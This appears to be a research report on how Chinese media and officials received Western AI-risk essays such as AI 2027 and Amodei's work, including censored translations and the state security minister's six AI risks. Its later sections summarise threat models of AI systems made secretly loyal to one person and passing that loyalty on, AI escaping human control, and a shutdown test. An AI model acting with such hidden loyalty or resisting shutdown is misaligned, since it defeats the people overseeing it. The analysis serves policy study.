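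It is harder to prove that Chinese institutions have borrowed tools from abroad. In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Seven months later, CAICT's alliance published its own AI Safety Commitments, which 22 companies have since signed. The names are nearly the same, and CAICT describes the two sets of commitments one after the other. But the alliance had drafted an "industry self-discipline pledge" on recommendation algorithms by 2020, so it already had the idea of company pledges before Seoul. The test methods in the 2026 report are a clearer case, because CAICT credits them to the foreign laboratories that devised them. The report recommends these methods to Chinese companies but doesn't show that any company has adopted them.

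Outside the army, there is little public evidence that Chinese institutions use foreign reports to counter a rival. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses an article in which two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, argue that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony. They propose regional organisations that share models, data and training as China's response to an American-led technology alliance. The article does not show that officials took up the proposal, though official work of this kind would probably stay confidential.

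## What Chinese media keep and leave out of Western AI risk essays

CAICT cited a Tencent news page for its summary of a *Science* article on extreme AI risks. So government analysts sometimes get Western writing from the same websites as the public, and whatever those websites cut may also be missing from official reports.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. Duff did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and published it in May in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

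### Four essays and their Chinese readers

All four essays expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from developing superintelligence.
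- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

| Essay | Chinese articles | Estimated readers | Articles that mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
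| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately |
| *AI 2027* | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | | 43% |

Sina Finance, Wall Street News and other large technology and finance outlets covered all four essays extensively. AI Era and Synced, two WeChat accounts that specialise in AI and have millions of followers each, published the best articles. *Situational Awareness* had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money.

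State-affiliated bodies showed little public interest. The Paper, a state media outlet, carried pieces on *AI 2027* and on Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found no other examples. Such bodies can also read an essay without publishing anything about it, so the count may understate official attention.

The readership estimates come from view counts. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. A view shows only that somebody opened a page, and a person who opened three articles on Amodei counts three times. Even a million separate readers would be about one in a thousand of China's internet users, who numbered 1.05 billion in 2023 (Law 2026, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*).

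Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's claims, and calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out and described him as "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of American chip controls against China. A user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers who are still discussing where to eat when the front of their car has already gone over a cliff. But an article that takes no position is not necessarily sympathetic, and Chinese outlets can more easily stay neutral about an essay after removing its attacks on the Chinese government.

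Duff's sample omits articles that platforms had already deleted. If platforms delete articles that criticise the party more often than others, the surviving articles make Chinese writers look more cautious than they were. The four essays are also unusually easy to publicise, since they have famous authors or a dramatic plot. A Forethought paper on path dependence has neither, and may get no Chinese coverage.

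### How the articles handled China

Fewer than half of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, which Duff considers a central theme of all four essays, and those that did almost always mentioned it in passing. The gap between *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay looks large but rests on few articles. The percentages would fit about 12 of 20 articles on *AI 2027* and 4 of 22 on Amodei. Differences between the essays may also explain part of the gap. *AI 2027* describes a race between the two countries, so it is hard to summarise without mentioning their competition, while Amodei covers five kinds of risk and discusses China mainly under one of them.

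The mildest changes made a passage less specific. The account Guixing GenAI (硅星GenAI) summarized Amodei's essay and discussed the misuse of AI "for seizing power", but didn't say that he had the Chinese government in mind. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". AI Era went further, publishing a shortened version of the *AI 2027* timeline that omitted everything about China.

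Writers could also change an essay's message through emphasis. In April 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on extinction risk with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Several Chinese sites carried a commentary that stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. A foreign proposal for a treaty between two great powers is easier to publicise in China than a warning about one-party rule.

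According to Duff, Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large provider of financial news, published a translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that names the party as a threat. Duff says the rest was intact, including the general account of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI.

### What one translation kept

Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026) is an apparently machine-produced English copy of that translation. It is missing much more than one paragraph from the section on seizing power in the original, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

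Amodei describes four tools that could help an autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. The copy has only three, because the item on surveillance is missing. In it, Amodei imagines AI that reads all electronic communications, lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and detects disloyalty early enough to stamp it out. Several other passages are missing too:

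- a warning that AI could produce a "global totalitarian dictatorship"
- a remark about TikTok as party propaganda aimed at children
- a demand that nobody sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the party
- a sentence saying that some uses of AI would permanently take away people's freedom and leave them in a totalitarian state with no escape

The sentence about a state with no escape is very close to a definition of AI-enabled lock-in.

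The cuts left visible gaps. The copy still refers to three earlier strategies that AI advice could improve, but lists only two of them. A later passage refers back to the missing item on surveillance. One deletion also changes the essay's meaning. Amodei ranks the actors that worry him "in order of severity", with the party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second. Without the party, the list begins with democracies, so a reader would conclude that he fears them most.

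Yet the copy keeps the main argument that AI could lock in autocracy. The argument is that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, that people often refuse to be too cruel, and that AI would remove this limit and could make such governments extremely difficult to reform or overthrow. The copy also keeps the warning that several rival powers could each repress their own populations, who would have no powerful AI with which to defend themselves. It even keeps some passages that a Chinese censor might be expected to remove first. These passages call Taiwan a democracy under attack, recommend that democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from within, and suggest that people may no longer be able to accept dictatorship once powerful AI exists.

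The copy omits every sentence in the section that names the party, but keeps the references to Taiwan and a blunt argument for keeping chips from China. It also drops the word "totalitarian", and in two places where Amodei wrote "totalitarianism", it has a phrase with "centralized". The Chinese words for totalitarian rule (极权) and centralised power (集权) are both pronounced *jiquan*, so the translator may have swapped them deliberately or by mistyping. The cuts seem to target sensitive words more than ideas. Some may be accidental, since a harmless clause about the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment is also missing. The copy doesn't show whether the translator, an editor or the software made each change.

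These cuts hide more from Chinese citizens than from officials. A citizen who reads the translation learns that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, but not that Amodei considers China the most likely place for this to happen. Officials already know who governs China, and the original essay is freely accessible there. The missing item on surveillance is a partial exception because it describes a technique in some detail, but Amodei says that China already uses AI for surveillance.

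If Chinese outlets treated a paper on lock-in the same way, they would keep its explanation of how lock-in happens and omit the country it names. But this is one translation, and Duff's count does not show how common the pattern is, because it covers articles that mentioned US-China competition, not articles that kept the account of authoritarian misuse.

### Nine early responses to *AI 2027*

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a smaller study posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, describes nine items, nearly all from the first few days after the scenario's release. They came from searches of news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, supplemented by an AI research tool. *AI 2027* was politically difficult for Chinese media to cover because it includes a possible coup against the party, a democratic revolution, and Chinese AI systems that betray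 the government.

| Item | Platform | Views | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article by AI Era | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Unknown | Removed from the timeline |
| Discussion with more than 36 answers | Zhihu | 155,480 | Discussed openly, with many complaints of bias |
| Video walkthrough | Bilibili | 105 | Mostly kept, but without the protests against the government |
| Subtitled podcast excerpt | Bilibili | 844 | Ends before the part on racing China |
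| Short retelling | Weibo | Not given | Brief mention of the race |
| Long analysis by Liu Wei | Personal blog | Not given | Covered in detail, calling China "East Big" |
| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin | 24 | Covered, including model theft and Taiwan |
| Light-hearted post | Tencent News | Not given | Rivalry removed |
| Short summary | Yumiok | Not given | Removed |

Five of the nine items mention the rivalry, close to the 60 per cent that Duff found a year later. The two results are not fully independent, because both studies include AI Era's article with the shortened timeline. The Paper's coverage of *AI 2027* was the same article, which a WeChat account published first and Sina Finance republished before The Paper did. The state outlet was therefore republishing a text that already left out China. Several items gave the scenario's length as 76 pages when it is 71, which suggests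 that writers were copying from one another. Duff's 61 sources probably also represent fewer than 61 separate decisions about what to leave out.

The LessWrong study describes audience engagement as consistently low. That is true of the blogs and videos, but the Zhihu discussion had more than 150,000 views, and nobody knows how many people read the article on Sina Finance or The Paper. The discussion is also the best evidence of what readers thought of the unedited scenario, since many seem to have read the English original. One user, though still critical, took it more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Others called it half science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Another asked why former OpenAI staff would hate China when, by that user's figure, 28 per cent of OpenAI's people were Chinese immigrants.

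The podcast excerpt contains only the first four sections of a three-hour interview, 46 minutes in all. The study treats the missing sections on China, nationalisation and misaligned AI as a sign of editorial caution, but the uploader may have grown tired of subtitling.

### Censorship as a signal of official concern

The LessWrong authors propose watching Chinese censorship for signs of how seriously the leadership takes the race to superintelligence. If Beijing came to see the race as critical to national security, they would expect censors to block foreign forecasts more consistently, discussion at home to become more tightly controlled and uniform, and officials to issue messages about China's own AI capabilities and ambitions. If forecasts like *AI 2027* kept circulating freely, they would take this as a sign that the leadership had not yet made the race a priority.

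Using censorship to infer whether leaders worry about superintelligence is a clever idea, because outsiders can see whether a website is blocked but can't read an internal reference. It works only if censorship is noticeably more likely when leaders are worried than when they aren't.

Self-censorship would produce most of the observed omissions in either case. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, describes how platforms such as WeChat and Weibo scan posts automatically and pass doubtful ones to human reviewers, while users avoid sensitive subjects or refer to them in code. An editor at a financial news company therefore has reason to delete the party's name from any hostile passage, whatever its subject. Both studies give self-censorship as the most likely explanation. The euphemisms support this explanation, since someone who writes "East Big" or "large state entities" wants to keep the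 subject without naming it directly.

Duff adds that editors may leave out geopolitics because their readers prefer news about technology. That could explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence, got only six articles, and why interest in Aschenbrenner revived when his fund did well. It doesn't explain why a translator would keep Amodei's thoughts on tax policy and gene synthesis but cut those on the party. It also doesn't fit the Zhihu discussion, where users kept bringing up China without an editor's encouragement. Readers' taste probably affects which essays get coverage, and fear of the censors affects what the articles leave out.

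A state order to suppress these ideas seems less likely than either. It should have made coverage more uniform and the originals harder to reach, but Duff found all four essays accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese writers discussed the rivalry directly. Censors can act much faster when they want to. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of it, and one WeChat user's private joke to a colleague about Xi and immortality never arrived.

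Even an official order would be hard to interpret. The LessWrong study says that Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise crowds, a point that undermines its own proposal. By that reasoning, the censors would block *AI 2027* if it started protests, even if the leadership cared little about superintelligence. A leadership that cared a great deal might leave it online so that Chinese engineers could read it.

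Later events provided a rough test of the proposal. On 25 April 2025, three weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Someone watching only the censors would have seen the scenario circulating freely and missed how much attention China's top leaders were giving AI. The proposal only partly failed this test, because it concerns the race to superintelligence in particular, and Xinhua's account of the session did not mention AGI.

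In May 2026 Duff concluded that China had no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI, because access was open and coverage varied. State-linked outlets became much more vocal over the summer. On 30 August the social media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) quoted Amodei's hopes for a world without most diseases in a post about his company, Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) identifies the account as an affiliate of the state broadcaster and says the post attacked Anthropic and set conditions for talks with Washington. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September Beijing dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering".

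Official messages of a sort had arrived, mostly about American companies, but suppression had not followed. On 10 September the state outlet Guangming Online carried a report from Global Times, also state media, that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to the translation in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Of the changes the LessWrong writers expected, official messaging now looks the most useful to watch. It shows what the government wants people to think, whereas an article with missing paragraphs may show only what one editor was afraid of.

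### From technology readers to officials

Duff suggests that commentators at outlets such as AI Era may influence policymakers and staff at China's leading AI companies, and cites Sheehan's account of how academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into regulation. The influence on companies is easy to believe, because their engineers are the natural audience for such accounts. The influence on policymakers is a guess, because neither study identifies any officials among the readers, and a count of a million views doesn't show whether there were any.

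Policy specialists may also read the same authors less kindly. When Fudan University's AI governance centre analysed a later essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it asked what commercial interests and political considerations were behind his proposals, and how far American regulation had exposed a gap between AI companies' safety claims and their interests. A technology account can present Amodei as a gentle man with a warning, but an adviser who has to explain American intentions to the government will want to know what he gains from giving it. The adviser may well read the original, including the paragraphs about the Communist Party. Someone with less time who relies on the Wallstreetcn translation could report that one of America's leading AI executives considers democracies the greatest danger.

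## How Chinese officials answered Western AI warnings in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published another essay on the dangers of AI, and this time the Chinese government answered within two days. China's minister of state security published his own list of dangers the day after the essay. Xi Jinping had set out an official position on AI risk two months earlier. These statements are the best public evidence of how senior Chinese officials interpret the risks Western authors describe. They came so close together that readers could easily mistake them for a single conversation.

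### Xi's speech of 17 July

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for open innovation, awareness of risk, respect for different civilisations and a larger role for the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). On risk, he said AI must always be under human control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which was almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls.

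Xi also asked larger questions about how people should live with machines that have begun to think, and how anyone can guarantee security when algorithms take part in decisions. People's Daily (2026) quoted these questions in November in *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (roughly, "Building the people's cybersecurity defences for the intelligent age").

Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control"), published two days after the speech, quotes more of what Xi said about risk. Xi argued that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of that list repeats his remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, but Xinhua's account of that session did not mention loss of control. By July 2026, Xi was publicly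 using the term, which is central to Western safety research.

"Human control" doesn't specify which humans. Xi treats control as the solution, which is right for an AI that might act against everyone. But if the risk is lock-in, where a ruler uses AI to hold power indefinitely, the ruler's control of AI is the problem. An official could agree with every Western warning about runaway AI without ever addressing lock-in.

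### Five days in September

Guangming Online carried the Global Times report on the three Anthropic researchers' doomsday warning on 10 September. Cowhig's translation shows that Global Times took the story from the American outlet Axios, which had published it two days earlier. Global Times called the researchers' concerns "chilling" and said the researchers did not describe the threat as imminent.

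Two days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies, said they agreed. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote Amodei as saying that slowing down worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In another passage they quote from the same text, he says that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and asks Washington to keep China behind by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

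Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on Sunday. The same day, Global Times attacked Amodei's essay in an editorial, and President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

Asked about Amodei's essay at a regular briefing on Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Headlines mostly mentioned only fear-mongering, which made him sound as if he were denying the danger. His other two complaints were about rivalry, and he did not say in the quoted remark that AI is safe.

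### Chen's six risks

Chen's essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator, the CAC. In its title, as given in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State security minister writes on AI governance"), Chen promises a strong "security barrier" for AI and the technology's "healthy and orderly development". In the translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he begins by quoting Xi's instructions from the April 2025 study session, then asks readers to study eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI. The first three cover its strategic importance, how to develop it and whom it should benefit.

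The risks come later. The financial website JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's state security minister: AI brings six major risks") reproduces Chen's list:

| Risk | What could happen | Whom or what Chen blames |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
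| Cyberattack | AI finds software flaws and combines them into attacks on infrastructure | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | AI gathers state data, trade secrets and personal information | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless Chinese users |
| Unequal development | Controls on technology hold other countries back | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Bias grows, responsibility becomes unclear and law falls behind | The technology and how people use it |
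| Warfare | The side with better algorithms gains the initiative | No one directly, though his example is the war between the US, Israel and Iran |

Chen puts political security first. He notes that China had more than 500 million AI users by June 2026 and says that AI-made propaganda directly threatens the security of China's politics, institutions and ideology. He means propaganda from enemies waging "public opinion war" and "cognitive war". His worry about what AI might lead citizens to believe assumes that their opinions still matter to the regime's survival, whereas writers on lock-in expect AI to make those opinions matter less.

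Chen's second item has the most specific foreign content. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking has entered a stage of industrial-scale flaw-finding, full automation and AI fighting AI. Whoever drafted the essay was following American model releases closely. But a ministry can learn the names of famous products much more easily than the argument of a research paper, and a security service has an obvious reason to track tools that could break into Chinese systems.

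On espionage, Chen criticises Chinese people who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also says outsiders could take over the device permissions of open-source AI agents, including one nicknamed "Lobster" that became a craze in the first half of the year.

The fourth item is a complaint about American policy, although Chen writes only of "the countries concerned". He says they use their lead in theory, model design and computing power to keep others behind, and justify this as protecting national security. That is a slightly odd objection from a minister of state security, since his own ministry invokes national security more than most. He lists four methods: blacklists of companies, technology controls, monopolies over industry standards, and "closed-source ecosystems", in which companies keep their models' code and weights to themselves. Xi made the same complaint in July,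 in less detail.

### Chen's proposed safeguards

In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen calls for better coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, and a new supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. Chen wants China to pass specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight, and wants researchers to study how AI is developing. Chen also calls for more work on the basic principles of AI and on China's own chips and software.

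Nothing on this list would slow AI development. Chen wants China to respond to foreign technology controls by developing its own technology faster, so in his plan security and speed support each other. Amodei argues that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, which makes speed itself a danger. Chen does worry that the law is lagging behind the technology, but he proposes legislating faster.

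The minister's call for research into AI trends matters to Western authors because it gives analysts a reason to read foreign forecasts. His ministry's think tank, CICIR, could do this reading, but it is not known whether any analyst has done so in response.

China Daily's summary, also an official outlet's version for foreigners, is milder than the Chinese text. It omits the war in Iran and the names of the American models. Chen wrote that AI is reshaping the world's economic structure, distribution of power, patterns of innovation and social governance, but the summary leaves out the distribution of power. He probably meant power among countries. Even so, this is one of the few places where an official text links AI with the distribution of power, and people who read only the English summary would miss it.

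### Was the essay a reply to Amodei?

Some foreign coverage, such as Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), presented Chen's essay and Guo's remark together. Bloomberg's more careful report, republished by Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), says that Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down and that there was no sign of coordinated timing.

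Chen's publishing habits support Bloomberg's reading. Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025) reports an article by Chen in a CAC magazine in mid-September 2025, and Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* reports another in the regulator's journal in September 2023, so he evidently writes for the CAC in September. A minister's essay also needs drafting and approval, which is hard to fit into the one day between Amodei's publication and Chen's. Chen could have known that American researchers were calling for a slowdown, since more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the US government for rules to slow development. He either chose not to discuss it or didn't think it important enough.

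Chen's categories have changed little since his earlier articles. In 2023 he was already warning about "AI-driven cognitive warfare" and called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. In 2025 he called the suppression of China's cyber technology industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, and accused some countries of monopolising the rules. In April 2026 he published a list of six threats in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. The list began with foreign-backed subversion and ended with the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

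Chen fitted AI into categories he had before Claude Mythos existed. Deepfakes fall under subversion, chip controls under rivalry, and data mining under espionage. Large security bureaucracies usually treat new technology this way. This suggests that one of his analysts reading a Western paper would have an obvious category for a passage on AI propaganda, but not for one on how a ruler's own AI system might acquire different goals.

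### What is missing from the six risks

Chen's list of risks omits AI escaping human control, insiders using AI to seize power, and AI companies becoming too powerful. Some of these omissions are more informative than others.

We can infer almost nothing from the list's omission of an insider threat. No minister of state security could publish a warning that a general or a colleague might use AI against Xi, even if his ministry feared this and was studying it intensively.

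Chen doesn't mention loss of control, though he could have done so at no risk because Xi had used the phrase in public two months earlier. The closest he comes is discussing opaque algorithms, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and agents that outsiders can hijack, none of which involves a system with aims of its own. The omission suggests that the ministry doesn't rank runaway AI among its main concerns. It may also reflect a division of labour, since the loss-of-control provisions in China's 2025 safety framework came from bodies under the CAC.

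Chen applies the language of monopoly to states rather than companies. The Chinese government has less reason than the American government to fear its own AI companies, because it can regulate or punish them as it likes. It has more reason to fear American ones, and commentators outside government, unlike Chen, have written about their power. Zhou (2026) argues in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* that "whoever gets to define and manage risk accumulates governance power". Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the major developers, and narrow exemptions from competition law so that they could discuss safety. On 18 September, six days after his essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build up model evaluation. Each company expects to commit at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. Zhou concludes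 that the companies creating the danger would help to design the system that restrains them.

This is an argument about the concentration of power, though it is aimed at a group of American companies and their funders. It has force because an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest, but it is a weaker reason to disbelieve the warnings. Zhou traces links between Anthropic's investors and the donors who pay for AI safety research, but a claim can benefit the people who fund it and still be true. Financial interest also doesn't easily explain the case of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that same week because, he said, neither it nor his former employer OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Cowhig reproduced the New York Times's news of the resignation next to the Global Times report, so readers could compare the two kinds of warning.

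### Suspicion of America and confidence in the state

Chinese officials may have been so unreceptive because they distrust American motives. Starting a slowdown in September 2026, with chip controls still in place, would have preserved an American lead, and the man proposing it had said he wanted one. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

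State media made the same objection but accepted that the risks exist. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (14 September), Chen Qingrui (2026) reports that Chinese experts criticised "winner-takes-all" thinking in Washington. According to one subheading, a winner cannot escape safety risks. Many Western safety researchers believe something similar.

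The other explanation is that Chinese officials think they could stop a dangerous AI. Lily Kuo made this case in a New York Times report on 27 September, which The Straits Times republished as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). She contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable machine with Beijing's simpler option, to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". An automatically generated summary published with the Straits Times version adds a cultural reason, that Chinese people see AI as part of nature and don't share Western ideas of apocalypse. This seems the weakest of the explanations, because the Chinese readership of *AI 2027* suggests that some people in China are also interested in apocalyptic accounts of AI.

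Confidence in the state is reasonable up to a point. The Chinese government controls the country's networks and can detain an engineer overnight, so it has more ways to stop a Chinese AI system than Washington has to stop an American one. But it can't shut down a server in Virginia, and Chen's second risk is that foreign AI will attack Chinese infrastructure. Chinese experts also know that switching a system off may not be simple. CAICT described Palisade's shutdown test in January, and in July Caixin carried an article on one-button shutdown with the word "paradox" in its headline.

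The two explanations lead to different predictions. If officials mainly distrust Washington, they should be willing to discuss AI risk on terms that don't leave China behind. If they mainly trust their own ability to shut AI down, they should have little interest in such talks. Xi's visit to Washington later in September gave some support to the first prediction. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), citing the White House announcement, reports that the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow AI development. During the visit, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control and called for joint work against its misuse.

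Agreeing to talk commits a country to little, however, and the talks had a poor record. The two countries had held no official AI dialogue since 2024, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed in May to restart it, but after repeated delays AI was left to share a pre-summit meeting with trade. Officials could also easily believe that China can manage its own AI and question why an American wants a slowdown, since anyone with that belief has less to gain from one.

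Trump's reaction suggests that the scepticism need not stem from authoritarian government. On 14 September he called talk of runaway AI a "hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference. SCSP also quotes him calling efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Trump and Chinese state media each said that a slowdown would help the other country. An author who fears that Beijing will take a research paper as evidence of American intentions could compare it with what Trump was saying publicly that week.

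### Whether China now has a state-led narrative

In May 2026 Duff's study of Chinese coverage of Western essays found no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI. Events since then have weakened that finding. Xi gave a speech, Xinhua ran a series of commentaries explaining it, and officials and state media kept repeating its main phrases. On 1 December, People's Daily (2026) was still quoting the speech in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for AI development"), which described safety and control as an increasingly important condition for high-quality development. The September statements also agree that AI is dangerous, that humans must control it, that China is handling it responsibly, and that the United States is using fear and national security to hold others back.

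These official responses give a state-led account of how to govern AI and why Americans issue warnings. They say much less about transformative AI itself. Xi asked how people should live with thinking machines, but the official statements do not say when AI might surpass people or how that would affect human work and political power. The White House's term for the new dialogue is "super intelligence", while Xi's was "human control". Duff was also studying press coverage, and an official line on Amodei doesn't require editors to treat *AI 2027* in any particular way.

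On 10 September, Global Times relayed a warning from Anthropic's researchers that AI could destroy humanity. Three days later, it attacked a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for avoiding that outcome. The two articles are consistent if the newspaper objects to American strategy and not to the idea that AI could become uncontrollable. A Chinese editor reading both would conclude that foreign warnings about AI can still be printed, at least when the danger comes from the AI itself.

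## Which Chinese readers would see analysis of AI-enabled lock-in

Warnings that people could use AI to seize power or keep it permanently are harder to publish in a one-party state than warnings about runaway AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is one of the most detailed warnings of the first kind. It is mainly about coups, with lock-in as a possible result, because the new rulers could use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

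### Three risk factors and the proposed safeguards

Forethought considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. It expects such AI to make coups easier in three ways:

1. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems that obey one person.
2. Somebody in charge of developing AI systems could make them secretly loyal to himself, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation.
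3. A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's.

These dangers make one another worse. For example, the head of a company with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide a secret loyalty from auditors, whose tools would be weaker.

One fictional scenario takes place in the United States in 2030. The government merges advanced AI development into a single project, and the project's director eventually declares himself head of state. Three shorter scenarios involve a company, an army and a popular president, and none of the four mentions China.

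Forethought proposes rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and barring any single person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Audits, and security strong enough to hold even against senior executives, would help enforce these rules. Forethought also wants to spread power by sharing information and AI capabilities with legislators, auditors and other independent groups.

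The account of the danger applies to autocracies as well as democracies, but Forethought designed the safeguards for democracies. A Chinese ministry could audit its models or buy from several suppliers, but it would have no opposition parties to share its most capable systems with.

### The search for Chinese versions

Nine web searches, most of them in Chinese, for versions of Forethought's report and related work returned only pages in English. In *Position*, one of the related works, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labour and thinking. They call this "gradual disempowerment". Two searches in Chinese for the idea found no Chinese version of the paper.

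The searches found no Chinese version, but this is weak evidence that none exists. They returned nothing at all from WeChat, Zhihu or CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, and a Chinese version would most likely be on one of those three. The searches also did not cover citations in Chinese papers or the 80,000 Hours profile, and did not include the title of *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

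Chinese readers don't necessarily need a published translation. Many of the Zhihu users who argued about *AI 2027* seem to have read it in English, and a browser can translate a web page in seconds.

The report's obscurity is a better reason to expect little Chinese coverage. A former chief executive of Google co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, yet it got only six Chinese articles. Forethought's report has no comparably famous author, and it has more than 120 notes. But it has well-connected reviewers, including Helen Toner of CSET and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* had an estimated million Chinese readers. A specialist in Beijing who follows either of them could easily have come across the report.

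### Who would read it, and who could act

The ratings below are judgements based on each group's habits and interests, because there is no public record of anyone in China reading the report. They are least certain for the Ministry of State Security, the army and party theorists.

| Readers | Chance of seeing the argument | Reason to care | Ability to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | High | It overlaps with their own work on deceptive models | Low, mostly through tests and advice |
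| AI company staff | Fairly high | They build the systems in question | High over their own models, low over the state |
| Technology media | Moderate | A dramatic American story | Low, but they decide what others see |
| Policy institutes | Moderate | Officials want American debates explained | Moderate, through reports and standards |
| Ministry of State Security | Moderate | Protecting party rule | High |
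| Army institutes | Moderate | Keeping control of autonomous weapons | High over military systems |
| Party theorists | Low | How AI affects labour and party leadership | Moderate, through doctrine |
| Top leaders | Very low for the text, low for a summary | Their own security | Highest |

The groups most likely to read the report are the least able to act on it, with the partial exception of company staff. So whether an author should worry that someone in China has read her paper depends on who read it.

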